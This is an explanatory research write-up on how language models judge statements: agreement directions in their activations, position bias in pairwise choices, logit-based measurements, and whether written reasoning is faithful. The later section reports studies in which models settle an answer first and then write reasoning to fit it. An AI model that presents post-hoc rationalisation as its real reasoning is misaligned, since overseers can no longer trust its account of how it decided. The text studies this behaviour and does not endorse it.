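For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.995 between the same statements' positions along two directions, one learned from opinions and the other from the letter task. The directions themselves correlate at only 0.640. They can still sort the statements almost the same way if the statements' vectors differ mainly in whether the model is about to answer "right" or "wrong".

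Lu and colleagues also tested how well a statement's position along the direction predicts the model's answer and whether the statement is true. The last two columns show AUC scores, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the direction separates the two groups perfectly.

| Model | Share of correct answers | Predicting the model's answer | Predicting the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.706 |
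| Mistral 7B | 0.51 | 1.000 | 0.887 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.969 | 0.748 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.71 | 0.986 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.78 | 0.938 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.90 | 0.978 | 0.961 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.92 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

In seven of the eight models, the direction predicts the model's answer better than it predicts the truth, as expected if it encodes agreement. The exception is Qwen2.5 72B, where the direction separates true from false statements almost perfectly, although the model gets 22% of them wrong. Such a model might order the letters correctly but answer with one of the two words too often. The same may be true to a lesser extent of Mistral, whose answers are no better than guessing.

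A change of wording would test the two explanations more directly. All of the letter statements used "comes before", so a statement was right exactly when the first letter was earlier. Adding "comes after" separates order from agreement:

| Statement | Is the first-listed name earlier? | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brian comes before Clara | Yes | Right |
| Brian comes after Clara | Yes | Wrong |
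| Clara comes before Brian | No | Wrong |
| Clara comes after Brian | No | Right |

A direction for the comparison should group the first two statements together, while a direction for agreement should group the first with the last.

Another result favours agreement. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations along the opinion direction, the model's choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect" changed, but its choices between neutral words such as "apple" and "banana" did not. They expect the direction to matter little in tasks that don't require a verdict. If so, it should have little effect when a model answers "Clara or Brian?" with a name.

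### What a score of 50% means

A model can score 80% on two-name questions without using any knowledge of the alphabet. If the correct name is listed first in 80% of the questions, a model that always picks the first name will score 80%. With balanced pairs, the same strategy scores 50%, which is about what a model would get by guessing.

A model's score on a small test can also be due to luck. In Lu and colleagues' task with whole words, which used 30 pairs of words, Llama 3.1 8B judged 61.7% of statements correctly. Even if the task included every pair in both orders, making 60 questions, random guessing would score between about 37% and 63% in 95 out of 100 tests, a range that includes the model's score.

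Showing each pair in both orders reveals a preference for a position. Suppose two models each answer questions about 100 pairs of names, with every pair in both orders:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with both answers right | 75 | 50 |
| Pairs with both answers wrong | 25 | 0 |
| Pairs where it picks the same position twice | 0 | 50 |
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 75% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but their errors have different causes. When Model 1 gets a pair wrong, it chooses the wrong name in both orders, perhaps because it misspells some names or is biased toward others. Model 2 never gets a pair wrong in both orders, but in half the pairs it chooses by list position. If researchers count only pairs with two right answers, a model that picks at random, independently each time, scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the name listed first scores 0%.

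*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), which uses language models to judge research ideas, recommends separately reporting pairs whose result depends on the order of the two items, because averaging over both orders hides them. It also counts the two orders as one case, since treating them as independent would double the apparent sample size.

Position preferences can be very strong. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 runs in which models chose between two texts. The share of choices that went to the first text ranged from 11% to 92%, and in the median run, the order of the texts determined the choice on 40% of the items. The preference can also change between runs. GPT-3.5 chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% of the time in another run of the same comparison on the same day. Position bias measured in one run may therefore not be enough to correct a later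 one.

A high score can hide a weak preference for the first option, because that preference doesn't change the answer when the model strongly favors the correct one. *Bits or permutations* (2026) cites a test of four models in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%.

### Measuring the lead in logits

Logit differences can reveal a preference even when it doesn't change the answer. They can also reveal knowledge of the alphabet in a model that seems to follow only position. Suppose Brian's logit minus Clara's is 2.5 when the prompt lists Brian first and -0.5 when it lists Clara first. The model picks the first-listed name both times, so it scores 50%. Half the sum of the two leads and half their difference separate the influences:

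average lead for Brian = (2.5 + (-0.5)) / 2 = 1

lead from being listed first = (2.5 - (-0.5)) / 2 = 1.5

Apart from position, the model favours Brian by one logit. This could come from alphabetical order or from a preference for the name itself. Pairing Brian with Anna helps to distinguish these explanations, because alphabetical order would favour Anna, while a preference for the name "Brian" would still favour him. Another test is to ask which name comes last, but a drop in accuracy on that question could also reflect how rarely reverse alphabetical order appears in training text, as *Embers of Autoregression* suggests for sorting.

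The logit difference compares only two replies, so "Brian" can score far above "Clara" even when the model is most likely to write "The". Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore use logits to see when a component lowers an option's score, and probabilities to see whether the model is likely to write that option.

If a model splits Marianne and Marilyn into several tokens and both names begin with "Mar", the first token's logit is the same for both. Researchers would have to add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each name instead. This sum tends to favour names with fewer tokens, because each extra token can only lower it.

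### Answers with written reasoning

Hindupur and colleagues studied a model that answers immediately. If a model first writes "Clara starts with C, Brian starts with B, and B comes before C", part of the comparison is in the text, and attention heads can read the letters and the result directly from those tokens. Patching the vector at "Clara" in the original question might then have no effect, because the model can get the C from the text it wrote. A single-pass account doesn't describe this process, although the model still needs a network pass to produce each word.

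Lu and colleagues tested statements such as "name comes before none" with two prompts. One told the model to compare the letters step by step before answering, and the other told it to answer first and explain afterwards. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, pushing the activations along the agreement direction changed the answers under both prompts. The effect was stronger when the model reasoned first, with a regression coefficient of 6.77, compared with 4.60 when it answered first.

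When the model answers first, its explanation can't have influenced the answer. When it reasons first, the edit might settle the answer early, so that the model writes reasons to fit it, which is how Lu and colleagues interpret the result. Or the edit might make the model more likely to accept each false step, such as "i comes before h", and the wrong answer would then follow from those steps. The experiment doesn't clearly separate these explanations, because the edit was active while the model wrote both the reasoning and the answer.

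Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found evidence, without editing the models, that a model's answer can be fixed before it writes out its reasoning. They had 15 models reason step by step through 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 runs when asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, and in 126 of 200 runs when asked the reverse. One of those 126 responses included the argument that "south" means little for places on different continents.

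Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair of questions as inconsistent only if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question. The rate was 13.5% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 7.4% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small budget for extended reasoning. Probes could partly detect the leaning before the reasoning began. The researchers acknowledge that changing the wording might also change which facts a model recalls. That is less of a concern with names, because the model needs the same letters in both orders.

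Written reasoning can also change the direction of a position bias. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype. With reasoning off, one model chose the stereotypical sentence 35% of the time when it came first and 94% of the time when it came second. With reasoning on, the model favoured the first sentence. Correcting for position bias using measurements from one mode could therefore worsen results in the other.

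Researchers could test whether a model uses its written comparison of names by editing the text before the model answers. If they changed "Brian starts with B" to "Brian starts with D" and removed any later statement of the result, a model that relies on the text should answer "Clara". If it still answered "Brian", it would probably be using the name in the question or an answer it had reached before it wrote the letters.
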